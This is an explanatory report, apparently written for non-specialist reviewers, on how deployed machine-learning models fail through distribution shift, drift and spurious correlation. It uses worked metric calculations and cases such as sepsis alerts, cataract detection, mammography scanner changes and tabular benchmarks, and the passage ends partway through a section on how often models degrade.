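# Distribution shift, drift and spurious correlation: how deployed machine-learning models fail, and how non-specialist reviewers can find out

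## What goes wrong when a model that passed its tests is put to use?

A machine-learning model is software that gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Given enough past cases, it can estimate how likely a patient is to have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or name the animal in a photograph. Organisations test such models before relying on them, but a model can pass those tests without any cheating and still fail in use. Often the cases it is used on differ from the cases it learned from, which researchers call distribution shift. They call it drift when the difference builds up after launch because the world has changed. Sometimes the model relied all along on a spurious correlation, which is a misleading pattern in its data.

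Many of the people who approve, buy, audit or oversee these models have no training in machine learning. Whether they can find out that a model is failing depends first on what its test result meant.

### From old cases to new ones

A developer starts with past cases that already have an answer. For a sepsis model, these might be last year's hospital records, each marked with whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. That answer is called the ground truth, and the developer treats it as correct when judging the model's output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines ground truth in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* as the best available method for establishing the true state of a thing, and that method can be wrong.

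The developer then splits the pile at random into training data and test data. An algorithm builds the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs on the training data come as close as possible to the known answers. The developer keeps the test data out of training to guard against overfitting, where a model fits its training cases so closely, including their accidental patterns, that it does badly on others. Finally, the vendor (the firm that sells or supplies the model, often the developer itself) installs it at a customer's site, where it receives new cases whose answers nobody has yet.

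Testing a model and putting it to use both rely on the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones. Randomly splitting the records into training and test sets ensures this for the test. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the two sets come from the same distribution when the data-generating process and the sampling method are both identical. Nothing guarantees this once the model is in use. A good score on last year's records from one hospital carries over to another hospital, or to next winter, only to the extent that the patients, equipment and staff habits stay similar, and a random split of the old records can't check whether they do.

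External validation, which tests a model on data from a different place or organisation, comes closer to showing how the model will perform in use, but it still relies on past cases. When the FDA asked for public comment on the problem, the trade magazine 24x7 reported the agency's view that current evaluation methods, which are often static or retrospective, do not predict how a device will behave in changing clinical settings.

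### Shift, drift and spurious correlation

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it meets in use. Suppose a firm builds a model on flat sales in a large city and then uses it to price farmhouses. The software has no fault in it; there are simply no farmhouses behind its estimates. (Specialists sort shifts into formal kinds, according to whether the inputs, the answers or the link between them changed.)

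Distribution shift can make a model perform much worse. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the training and test cases differ in ways that arise in practice. In one, a model trained on photographs from some wildlife cameras has to identify animals at other cameras. In another, a model trained on satellite images has to classify land use in later years and across regions. On all ten, models with standard training did substantially worse outside their training conditions than inside them. The land-use model was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. These figures don't show how often shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where it did. They left out several others they had examined, including street scenes for autonomous driving and some sets of product reviews, where the shift caused no appreciable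 drop in performance.

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after a model goes into use. If the house-price model stays in use in its own city for five years while prices climb, its estimates will be too low even for the streets it was trained on. In health data, the causes range from more accurate measuring technology to changes in the population's age or diet, according to Rotalinti and colleagues (2026), who report the consensus of an expert working group in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*. The FDA glossary uses "data drift" more broadly, to include differences between one medical practice and another, so the word in a vendor's document may refer to a gap that already existed on the day of installation.

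A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the data at hand but has no dependable link to the task. A model that relies on such a pattern is using a shortcut. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can score well at finding cows by detecting grass, then fail on a cow on a beach.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network (a common type of model made of layers of simple connected units) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to the level of random guessing. It had sorted the pictures by location, not shape. At least three rules would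 have passed the original test: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the same source could have shown which rule the network was using.

A shortcut can go unnoticed until a shift exposes it. A model that recognises cows by the grass around them works as long as the cows stay on grass. The shift may look irrelevant to people who know the job, since they would still recognise a star that had moved to another corner of the image. Drift can expose a shortcut gradually, as a pattern that held at launch weakens month by month. Models can also fail without a shortcut. The house-price model may have used floor area and street, just as an estate agent would, but five years of rising prices still left its estimates much too low.

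Both experiments date from 2020 and use networks that are old by the standards of the field. But the argument about testing applies to any kind of model, because two rules that give the same answer on every test case get the same score.

### Why the failures are quiet

Ordinary software often stops or logs an error when something goes wrong, such as when someone enters a name in a date field. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems, by contrast, "tend to fail silently". A photograph from an unfamiliar camera is still a grid of pixels, and a patient with a new disease still has a temperature and a pulse. Because the input is in the right format, the model still produces a score.

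A wrong prediction can also have a high confidence score. The score reflects whatever features the model uses, so a case with those features can score high however odd it is otherwise. An image model may label a lush, hilly landscape with no animal in it as a herd of grazing sheep, as Geirhos and colleagues mention, and on the screen that label looks the same as a correct one.

The most direct way to check a deployed model is to compare its answers with the truth, but the truth tends to come late. A company that predicts which customers will leave has to wait and see who leaves, and a lender may wait years. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that correct answers are often absent or delayed, so organisations commonly watch for changes in the incoming data instead, and that these changes do not show how the model's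 performance was affected. Eight years earlier, Rabanser and colleagues had pointed out that data shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. People would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every change.

So people tend to discover failures by luck. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal or policy experts. Most could describe particular models that had failed, and in nearly every case somebody had found the problem by chance or through an improvised check. One computer scientist recalled a laboratory computer system (ordinary software, not a model) that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. A legal and policy expert compared a large academic health system,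 where people watch how well a model works, with a community care centre in southern Idaho: "It's gonna break in the second place and we're not gonna notice." The interviewees were found partly through personal contacts, and all of them do some academic research. Their accounts are good evidence of how failures come to light, but they don't show how common failures are.

### Measuring how well a model does

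In this made-up example, 10 of 100 hospital patients have sepsis. A model gives each patient a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that the hospital sets.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has sepsis | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Does not have sepsis | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 72 of 90, also 80%. But only 8 of the 26 alerts that the nurse answers are correct, a positive predictive value of 31%. Accuracy is a poor guide in this example because the model is right about 80 of the 100 patients, while a model that never raised an alert would be right about 90.

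Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 5 of the 100 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 4 correct alerts and 19 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 17%. A vendor that truthfully quotes the value from one hospital can therefore mislead another where sepsis is more or less common.

Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. The choice of threshold should depend on the consequences, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that it should be made for medical reasons, not statistical ones. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps clinicians choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Experts often recommend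 a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A committee with no statisticians can debate where to set the threshold, and probably should.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures only how well a model ranks patients, without using a threshold. Pairing each of the 10 patients with sepsis with each of the 90 without gives 900 pairs. If the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 765 of them, the AUC is 0.85. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. According to Van Calster and colleagues, no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful, because the measure doesn't account for the consequences of errors.

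A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the event occurs. In the FDA glossary's example, if a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 in every 100 such patients have it. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated, so a vendor's sheet that reports only an AUC, which measures ranking, doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate. For example, the ADNEX model reached an AUC of 0.91 in an external validation on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but put even women at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery.

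### The people who have to decide

Reviewers sit on hospital committees and research ethics boards, work in procurement and audit, or work for regulators that oversee far more than software. They decide whether an organisation buys a model, where and at what threshold it runs, who hears about complaints, and when to switch it off. Much of the evidence on how well they do this comes from medicine, as does the most direct discussion of whether they are prepared for it.

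In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) asked whether clinicians were prepared to recognise when an AI system was failing. Hospitals were already using these systems regularly and regulatory oversight was patchy, so the job of identifying and reporting problems fell largely to clinicians, some of whom also governed the systems as administrators. Their main worry was "dataset shift", their name for a mismatch between development data and real cases that makes a system underperform, and they offered a checklist for clinicians and governance committees.

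The letter's main example is a common sepsis-alerting model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. The University of Michigan Hospital had to deactivate it in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed who the patients were and what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising spurious alerts. The oversight worked, but spurious alerts are among the easiest failures of this kind to notice, and the chair of the committee that switched the model off also co-wrote the letter. Finlayson and colleagues call the case extreme and warn that many causes of shift are subtler. We can learn little from it about how a committee without such a chair would cope with a model that failed to flag patients with sepsis.

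The letter raised the question without testing anyone, and later evidence is only partly reassuring. Interviews at 13 US academic medical centres in late 2022 and early 2023, summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, found that some had explicit and thorough review procedures, while at others a single person decided whether to adopt a model, with no consistent requirement to evaluate it. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, research on health professionals still focuses mainly on their willingness to use AI tools, and employers and educators seldom require or test the ability to interpret external validation figures.

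## How can the cases a model meets differ from those it learned from?

When a hospital buys a model, its patients, machines and ways of keeping records may each differ from those the developer had. Some differences hardly matter, while others make the model nearly useless. One common kind can leave the model's accuracy unchanged but turn most of its alerts into false alarms. We need a little notation to tell these differences apart.

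### Covariate, label and concept shift

The letter x stands for everything the model receives about a case, and y stands for the correct answer. In a very crude flu model at a walk-in clinic, x could be whether the patient has a fever, and y whether the patient has flu. P means the share of cases, and the upright bar means "among", so P(y|x) is the share of cases with answer y among those with input x.

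Suppose 1,000 patients come to the clinic. Of the 500 with a fever, 300 have flu. Of the 500 without a fever, 100 have flu. The joint distribution, P(x,y), gives the share of patients with each combination of input and answer. Here, 300 of the 1,000 patients, or 30%, have both a fever and flu.

There are two ways to get to that 30%. One starts from the patients with a fever, P(x) = 50%, and takes the share of them who have flu, P(y|x) = 60%. The other starts from the patients with flu, P(y) = 40%, and takes the share of them who have a fever, P(x|y) = 75%. Both multiplications give 30%, and the same holds for any input and answer:

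P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Distribution shift means that P(x,y) in use differs from P(x,y) in the training data. At least one of the factors that multiply to give P(x,y) must then have changed, and the formal kinds of shift are named after the factor that changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (which statisticians call covariates), P(x), changes, but P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". New equipment often causes covariate shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) mentions a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough, and that members of the public then use with their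 own phones' microphones.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease is rarer in the new town, but the people who have it have the same symptoms.

In concept shift, the probability of an answer given the input, P(y|x), changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) note in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that competing clinical criteria give the diagnosis "sepsis" widely different meanings. The same patient record could therefore count as sepsis at one hospital and not at another.

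How a site gets its cases strongly affects which kind of shift it sees. *TAFFY* (2026), which describes a model for data in tables, creates covariate shift artificially by favouring some rows over others based only on their inputs, which leaves P(y|x) unchanged. A clinic that takes only patients over 65 does much the same, provided that the model receives the patient's age. But if a clinic takes only patients whose family doctor suspected something, the doctor may have noticed things that aren't in the record, so its patients can have a higher chance of disease than other patients with the same record.

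The usual definition of concept shift needs the old and new inputs to overlap, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that they may not. If the training data had no farmhouses, there is no earlier link between a farmhouse and its price to compare with the present one.

### What each kind does to accuracy

Suppose the clinic's model labels every patient with a fever "flu" and everyone else "no flu". The table shows the results of using this rule at three other made-up clinics, each with 1,000 patients.

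| Clinic | With fever (of whom flu) | Without fever (of whom flu) | Rule is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule was made | 500 (300) | 500 (100) | 70% |
| Covariate shift: more patients have a fever | 800 (480) | 200 (40) | 64% |
| Label shift: flu is rarer | 375 (75) | 625 (25) | 67.5% |
| Concept shift: malaria causes most fevers | 500 (100) | 500 (100) | 50% |

Under covariate shift, the rule is still correct for 60% of patients with a fever and 80% of those without. Its overall accuracy drops only because the second clinic sees more patients with a fever. At a clinic where only 200 patients had a fever, accuracy would rise to 76%, again because of the mix of patients and not because the rule had improved. Real models carry a further risk. Even if the link between input and answer holds everywhere, a model can learn it only for the kinds of input in its training data, and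 it may do little better than guessing on other kinds, as with the cartoons.

Under label shift, the rule still catches 75% of flu cases and clears two thirds of the other patients. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same under pure label shift because each depends on what cases and non-cases look like, not on how many of each there are. Accuracy changes unless sensitivity and specificity are equal. But only 20% of patients with a fever now have flu, down from 60%, so "no flu" is now the better guess for them.

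Concept shift does the most damage here and is the hardest to detect in advance. The number of patients who arrive with a fever is the same as at the original clinic, so someone who checked only the incoming data would find nothing unusual.

The three kinds of shift overlap. Label shift also changed P(y|x) in the flu example, and covariate shift also changed the number of flu cases. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, say that almost all real shifts mix the three in unknown proportions. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to find anyone who can attribute a shift to just one kind. The kinds still help a reviewer work out what could go wrong at a particular site and which of the vendor's figures would hold there.

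### The same model where the disease is rarer

A vendor offers a screening model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It comes from a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and the buyer wants to use it in a general population where 2% do. The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from the three figures:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

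At the specialist clinic this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. In the general population it is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%.

Out of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 200 have the disease. The model flags 180 of them, along with 80 of the 800 who don't have it. Out of 1,000 people in the general population, only 20 have the disease. The model flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 who don't have it, the same 10% false-alarm rate as at the clinic. Staff who used to follow up 1.4 alerts for each real case found now follow up more than six.

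The model is unchanged, and its sensitivity and specificity are still both 90%. Because those two figures are equal, its accuracy is also 90% in both places. The buyer could not tell from these three figures that five alerts in six will be wrong. Any risk percentages the model gives for individual patients will also be too high, because it learned them where the disease was ten times as common.

The calculation assumes pure label shift, and its result may well be too optimistic. Patients who reach a specialist clinic often have more advanced disease than those found by screening, which makes their cases easier to recognise. If that is true of the disease in question, sensitivity will also fall in screening. Still, reviewers can use the formula without access to the model or training in machine learning. They do need the local prevalence, which a hospital can often estimate from its own records.

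### Two medical models at other clinics

In *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data*, Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues (2019) built a model that predicts whether a patient's rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, will be under control at the next visit. The model uses up to a year of the patient's scores, blood tests and medicines. They developed it at a university hospital in San Francisco, then tried it at a safety-net hospital in the same city, a public hospital that treats people whether or not they can pay.

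The model's AUC was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.96) on 116 patients the researchers had held back at the university hospital, but 0.74 (0.65 to 0.83) on 117 patients at the safety-net hospital. For every 100 pairs of one patient whose disease would be under control and one whose wouldn't, the model put 9 in the wrong order at the university hospital and 26 at the safety-net hospital. It did worse at the safety-net hospital even though the researchers had given it more training data before testing it there, by refitting it on all 578 of their university patients.

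The two groups of patients were close in age and sex, and different in most other ways that the researchers recorded.

| | University hospital | Safety-net hospital |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 51% | 12% |
| Typical gap between disease scores | 100 days | 180 days |
| Patients prescribed biologic drugs | 63% | 29% |
| Record system | Epic | eClinicalWorks |

Norgeot and colleagues didn't work out which of these differences caused the problem. The time between scores is a plausible cause. The model divides a patient's past year into periods of 120 days, and past disease scores were by far its most useful input. If a patient gets a new score every 180 days, some of those periods will have no score.

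The imported model still did better than the safety-net hospital's alternatives, so the drop in performance was not by itself a reason to refuse it. A model of the same design trained on 125 of the hospital's own patients reached an AUC of only 0.62, and predictions from a patient's latest score were close to chance. Adjusting the imported model with local data did not improve it, perhaps because there was so little data. Norgeot and colleagues called the result promising, while Finlayson and colleagues list it as an example of a model that didn't transfer to a new hospital. Both readings are fair. The hospital could not rely on the original AUC of 0.91, but 0.74 may be good enough, depending on what its doctors would do with the predictions.

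In the second case, accuracy fell further below the first reported results, even though the system had already passed a test at other hospitals. CC-Cruiser diagnoses cataracts in children, and its developers trained it on 886 photographs of eyes from one specialist centre in China. IEEE Spectrum's *Ophthalmologists vs. AI* reported that in the pilot it was 98.87% accurate in a computer simulation and 98.25% accurate on 57 images from three hospitals that didn't specialise in the condition. The article's headline called the contest with human doctors a tie.

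Lin, Li and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at five eye clinics across China, reported in *Diagnostic Efficacy and Therapeutic Decision-making Capacity of an Artificial Intelligence Platform* (2019). They randomly assigned 350 children to diagnosis by CC-Cruiser or by a senior consultant, and compared both with the judgement of cataract experts. CC-Cruiser got about 87.4% of diagnoses right, and the consultants about 99.1%. For the choice of treatment, the figures were 70.8% and 96.7%. Because the children were assigned at random, the consultants' scores make it hard to argue that the trial's cases were too difficult.

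The three-hospital test gave only limited evidence, even though it looked like what a careful reviewer would ask for. Its 98.25% accuracy meant getting 56 of 57 images right, and a system with a true accuracy of 91% would do at least that well in about one of every 30 such tests. Three friendly hospitals also can't represent all the clinics that might use the system later.

Two years after the trial, the same group published a partial fix. In *Improving the Generalizability of Infantile Cataracts Detection* (2021), Jiang, Lei and colleagues wrote that photographs from a single centre had not represented the variety found elsewhere. They built a new version that was better at finding the lens in the picture. When they trained it only on the original centre's images, it graded the severity of cataracts correctly about 94% of the time at that centre and about 85% on images from four other clinics.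 Adding a few hundred images from those clinics to the training data raised the 85% to about 92%. Accuracy in detecting a cataract was 98% at the original centre and 95% at the other clinics, a smaller drop, and it also recovered with the added images.

The final test images for the repair came from the same four clinics as the added ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform at a clinic that contributed none. The researchers also left out low-quality photographs, which a working clinic cannot always do. More broadly, *Artificial intelligence across the cataract care continuum*, a systematic scoping review, found that studies of cataract detection most often stop at internal testing, and it lists performance across populations, devices and image quality as a gap in the evidence.

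### A new scanner and an old threshold

Different equipment can raise or lower all of a model's scores without changing their order, as with the ovarian-tumour probabilities divided by 100. A fixed threshold is then in the wrong place, but the AUC doesn't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested how a change of scanner affects a breast-screening model. They trained the model to detect cancer in mammograms and set its threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then ran it with the same threshold on scans from three other manufacturers' machines, with about 4,000 women for each manufacturer. The model still ranked images well on all three, but the balance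 between missed cancers and false alarms changed substantially on each.

The researchers measured performance with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a worthless test gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The index was 0.60 and 0.64 on two of the new scanners, but 0.295 on the third. The third scanner's images came from Hungary and all the others from the UK, so the women and the clinics differed along with the machine, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But the balance also changed suddenly in a simulation with the original scanner, where the researchers only made the images sharper, as a manufacturer's software update might.

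Their correction adjusts the scores without changing the model. It ranks the scores from each scanner separately, then matches them by position. If 0.7 is higher than 90% of scores on the new scanner, and 0.5 is higher than 90% of scores on the old one, the method turns 0.7 into 0.5. The old threshold then applies again. The method doesn't require knowing which women have cancer, which is a great advantage in screening, where that answer comes later. Scans from 250 women were enough in these experiments, and many screening sites see 500 women within days.

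The correction raised Youden's index from 0.295 to 0.651 on the Hungarian scanner. On the other two scanners, it largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity but barely changed the index. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, a company with a commercial interest in such models.

Matching the scores by position makes the model flag about the same share of women as it did on the old scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that if cancer is more common among the new women, the correction will lower their scores and hide some of the extra cases. The method assumes that prevalence is roughly the same and that only the images have changed, and it can't help if the model can no longer rank women by risk. The researchers advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so that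 a person can look for it.

### Loans, schools and colleges

Most of the well-documented cases are medical, but the arithmetic has nothing to do with medicine. TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, is a collection of 15 prediction tasks on tabular data, the rows and columns in which banks, schools and governments keep their records. For each task, the researchers trained models on some groups of cases and tested them both on new cases from those groups and on cases from a different group. These are some of the non-medical results, for a carefully tuned model of a standard type:

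| What the model predicts | How the new cases differ | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity credit line | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | −22.6 |
| Whether a college has a low completion rate | Type of institution | −11.2 |
| Whether a person voted in a US presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
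| Whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

As with the WILDS collection, the researchers picked datasets in which a drop occurred, so the table isn't evidence of how common drops are. It does show that their size varies widely. The income model performed almost as well in another region, while the model for students' answers became nearly useless at another school.

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including several designed to withstand shift. None of the methods designed for shift consistently beat the ordinary ones. Some narrowed the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar cases, but partly by being less accurate on the familiar ones. As of 2023, therefore, a vendor's statement that it had used a "robust" training method was weak evidence that its model would stay accurate on tabular data when the cases changed.

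Two other findings are more encouraging for a buyer. Models that did better on familiar cases generally did better on unfamiliar ones too, so comparing two products on the developer's data still has some value. The drop in accuracy was also closely related to how much the share of positive answers had changed. This is only a correlation across 15 tasks, but a buyer can check for such a change. A bank, for example, knows roughly what proportion of its borrowers repay and can ask the vendor for the same proportion in the training data.

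### When only one group is affected

Overall accuracy is an average, so a model can do very badly on a small group without lowering it much. For example, a model might be right for 92% of patients in every group at the hospital where it was developed. At a new hospital, its accuracy is still 92% for nine-tenths of patients but only 62% for the remaining tenth, who all belong to one group. Its overall accuracy there is 89%. A committee might well accept that three-point drop without learning that accuracy for one group had fallen by 30 points.

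A model's performance can drop for only one group because a shift can affect only part of a population. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the whole population, from local covariate shift, which affects only certain parts of it. If a screening service adds a second scanner and keeps the first, only the women scanned on the new machine get altered scores. For this reason, Roschewitz and colleagues fit their correction separately for each scanner.

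A group may also have been too small in the training data for the model to learn much about it. Finlayson and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on white patients may do worse for under-represented racial or ethnic groups, which they treat as a special case of dataset shift. TableShift has similar examples. A model that predicted who had public health insurance lost 14.5 points when the test cases differed from the training cases in disability status, and a model for diabetes lost 4.5 points when they differed in race.

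A disease can also be more common in one group than in another. Even if a model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, a larger share of its alarms will be false in the group where the disease is rarer.

A reviewer can ask for results by age, sex or ethnicity, but the records don't identify some of the groups that matter. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses hidden stratification, in which a category contains subgroups that the dataset's makers may never have considered, such as pictures taken in different light.

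Even when a group appears in the records, it may include too few people to judge how well the model works for them. The safety-net hospital in the arthritis study had 19 African American patients among its 242. If they were split evenly between training and testing, about nine were in the test, and one extra error would change the measured accuracy for that group by 11 percentage points.

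## How does a model that worked at first get worse over time?

A model that works well when a hospital tests it on its own patients can be failing three years later, even if nobody has touched the software. The patients, their treatment, or the machines and record systems that supply the model's inputs may have changed. The model may also have distorted its own results by prompting staff to act. A reviewer also has to rule out the simpler explanation that the model never worked at that hospital.

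### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Rotalinti and colleagues give five to ten years as an example of gradual drift, and days or weeks for abrupt drift.

Finlayson and colleagues summarise research on a model of cardiovascular risk whose predictions gradually became less accurate over the years. The best explanation is the spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Patients with the same details came to have a different risk, which is called concept shift.

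When the agency that runs the US public health insurance programmes changed its billing rules, introducing new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had probably begun to record milder or different illnesses as sepsis, since it is unlikely that nearly three times as many people suddenly fell ill. A model trained on the old records would have learned a different definition of a case from the one used in the new records.

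Some drift is seasonal. At a walk-in clinic, the share of feverish patients who have flu rises each winter and falls each summer, so a flu model that did well in January can seem to fail in July and then recover without being changed. Three months of falling performance are therefore weak evidence of a lasting problem until someone compares them with the same months of the previous year.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States from people's web searches, failed both suddenly and gradually. It was accurate at first, but as Finlayson and colleagues recount, it relied too heavily on simple seasonal trends and made too little use of other public data. The season was a shortcut that worked only while flu kept to the winter, and the model completely missed the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, which didn't follow the usual season. It also got steadily worse over the years,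 until it markedly overestimated how much flu there was.

### When the record changes and the patients don't

The data a model receives about patients can change even when the patients do not. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening system that began recalling three times as many women for further tests after a software update to the mammography equipment. The model had not changed, but the update had slightly altered the images, much as in the simulation with sharpened mammograms.

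A change of record system caused similar problems in intensive care. Researchers had trained a model to predict which patients would die, using laboratory tests and vital signs such as heart rate. Its performance dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced its data-management software, CareVue, with MetaVision. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the new software recorded even the same measurements slightly differently. For example, if the software stores a patient's pulse under a new name, the model may treat the pulse as missing, even though a nurse would hardly notice the change.

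*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021), a review of 15 medical studies, reports that the only successful repair to the inputs was to have clinical experts go through the entries by hand and group those that meant the same thing. Automatic matching to a standard medical vocabulary didn't work, and neither did a statistical method for condensing the inputs. Retraining on the previous year's records also protected the model.

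A change in coding rules can have the same effect across a whole country. In October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list of codes they use to record diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, in which the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20% at the switch.

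The health news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT measured what such changes could do to sepsis models. Yang, Karstens and colleagues, in *AI Gone Astray*, used the intensive-care records of about 50,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They couldn't get hold of the commercial models, so they built imitations from the published lists of inputs. One used more than 40 kinds of input, like Epic's model, including diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results. The other used only age and six vital signs, like a model from the company Dascena. They trained both on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years. These are the AUCs for the neural-network versions:

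| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list without ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena's list | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

The first model ended up barely better than chance, and most of the decline came from the diagnosis codes. It had learned only the old codes, so it couldn't use the new ones. The codes had added little to begin with, since the network scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them when patients from all years were mixed in training and testing.

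The steepest fall, from 0.729 to 0.525, was in a neural network that Epic wasn't selling, although people often quote it as the decline of Epic's model. Epic's first version was a logistic regression, a simpler type of model that adds up weighted inputs. Yang and colleagues also tried that type with Epic's inputs, and its AUC fell from 0.706 to 0.626. Removing the codes barely changed this result (0.715 to 0.633). The researchers also never retrained their models, which a hospital might do.

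Part of the remaining decline came from changes in the study's sepsis labels, which depend partly on when clinicians take samples to look for infection. Over the decade, staff took fewer samples in a patient's first ten hours in intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Clinical sources told the researchers that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its mix of patients, and therefore its sampling habits.

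### When a model changes its own record

A useful model prompts people to act, and their actions change the outcomes later used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of those cases. The records then contain 20 patients with sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 20% when it should be 40%. If the nurses had prevented more cases, it would appear even lower.

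Retraining can turn this into a loop. A new model trained on that record will learn that patients with these signs have a 20% risk, which is true only if someone treats them early. If 20% is below the alert threshold, the alerts stop, so the early treatment stops too, and the risk goes back to 40%.

Hospital records can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, an international definition that researchers often apply automatically to these records, a patient counts as having sepsis only if there are signs of organ dysfunction and a clinician suspected an infection. Researchers infer that suspicion from orders for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient is counted as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly.

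Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for Epic's newer model. They offer as reassurance that sepsis rates at the four health systems they studied didn't change after the new model arrived, and that all four had already been using alerts from the old one. But the second fact weakens the first, because if the old alerts were already affecting what was recorded, comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model arrived wouldn't reveal it.

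It is hard to tell how much of a change comes from feedback. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert can alter the patient's condition, the doctor's orders and the link between the two all at once, and they regard working out how much each such cause contributes as an unsolved problem. Outside medicine, the missing outcomes can be more obvious. For example, a lender that turns down everyone with a low score never finds out which of them would have repaid.

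### How often models get worse, and whether retraining helps

Articles about drift often claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. It counted a model as degraded if its error grew with time since training. The percentage therefore describes unmaintained models in an experiment, not products in use. It also doesn't measure how much worse the models got, and a small rise in error may not matter.

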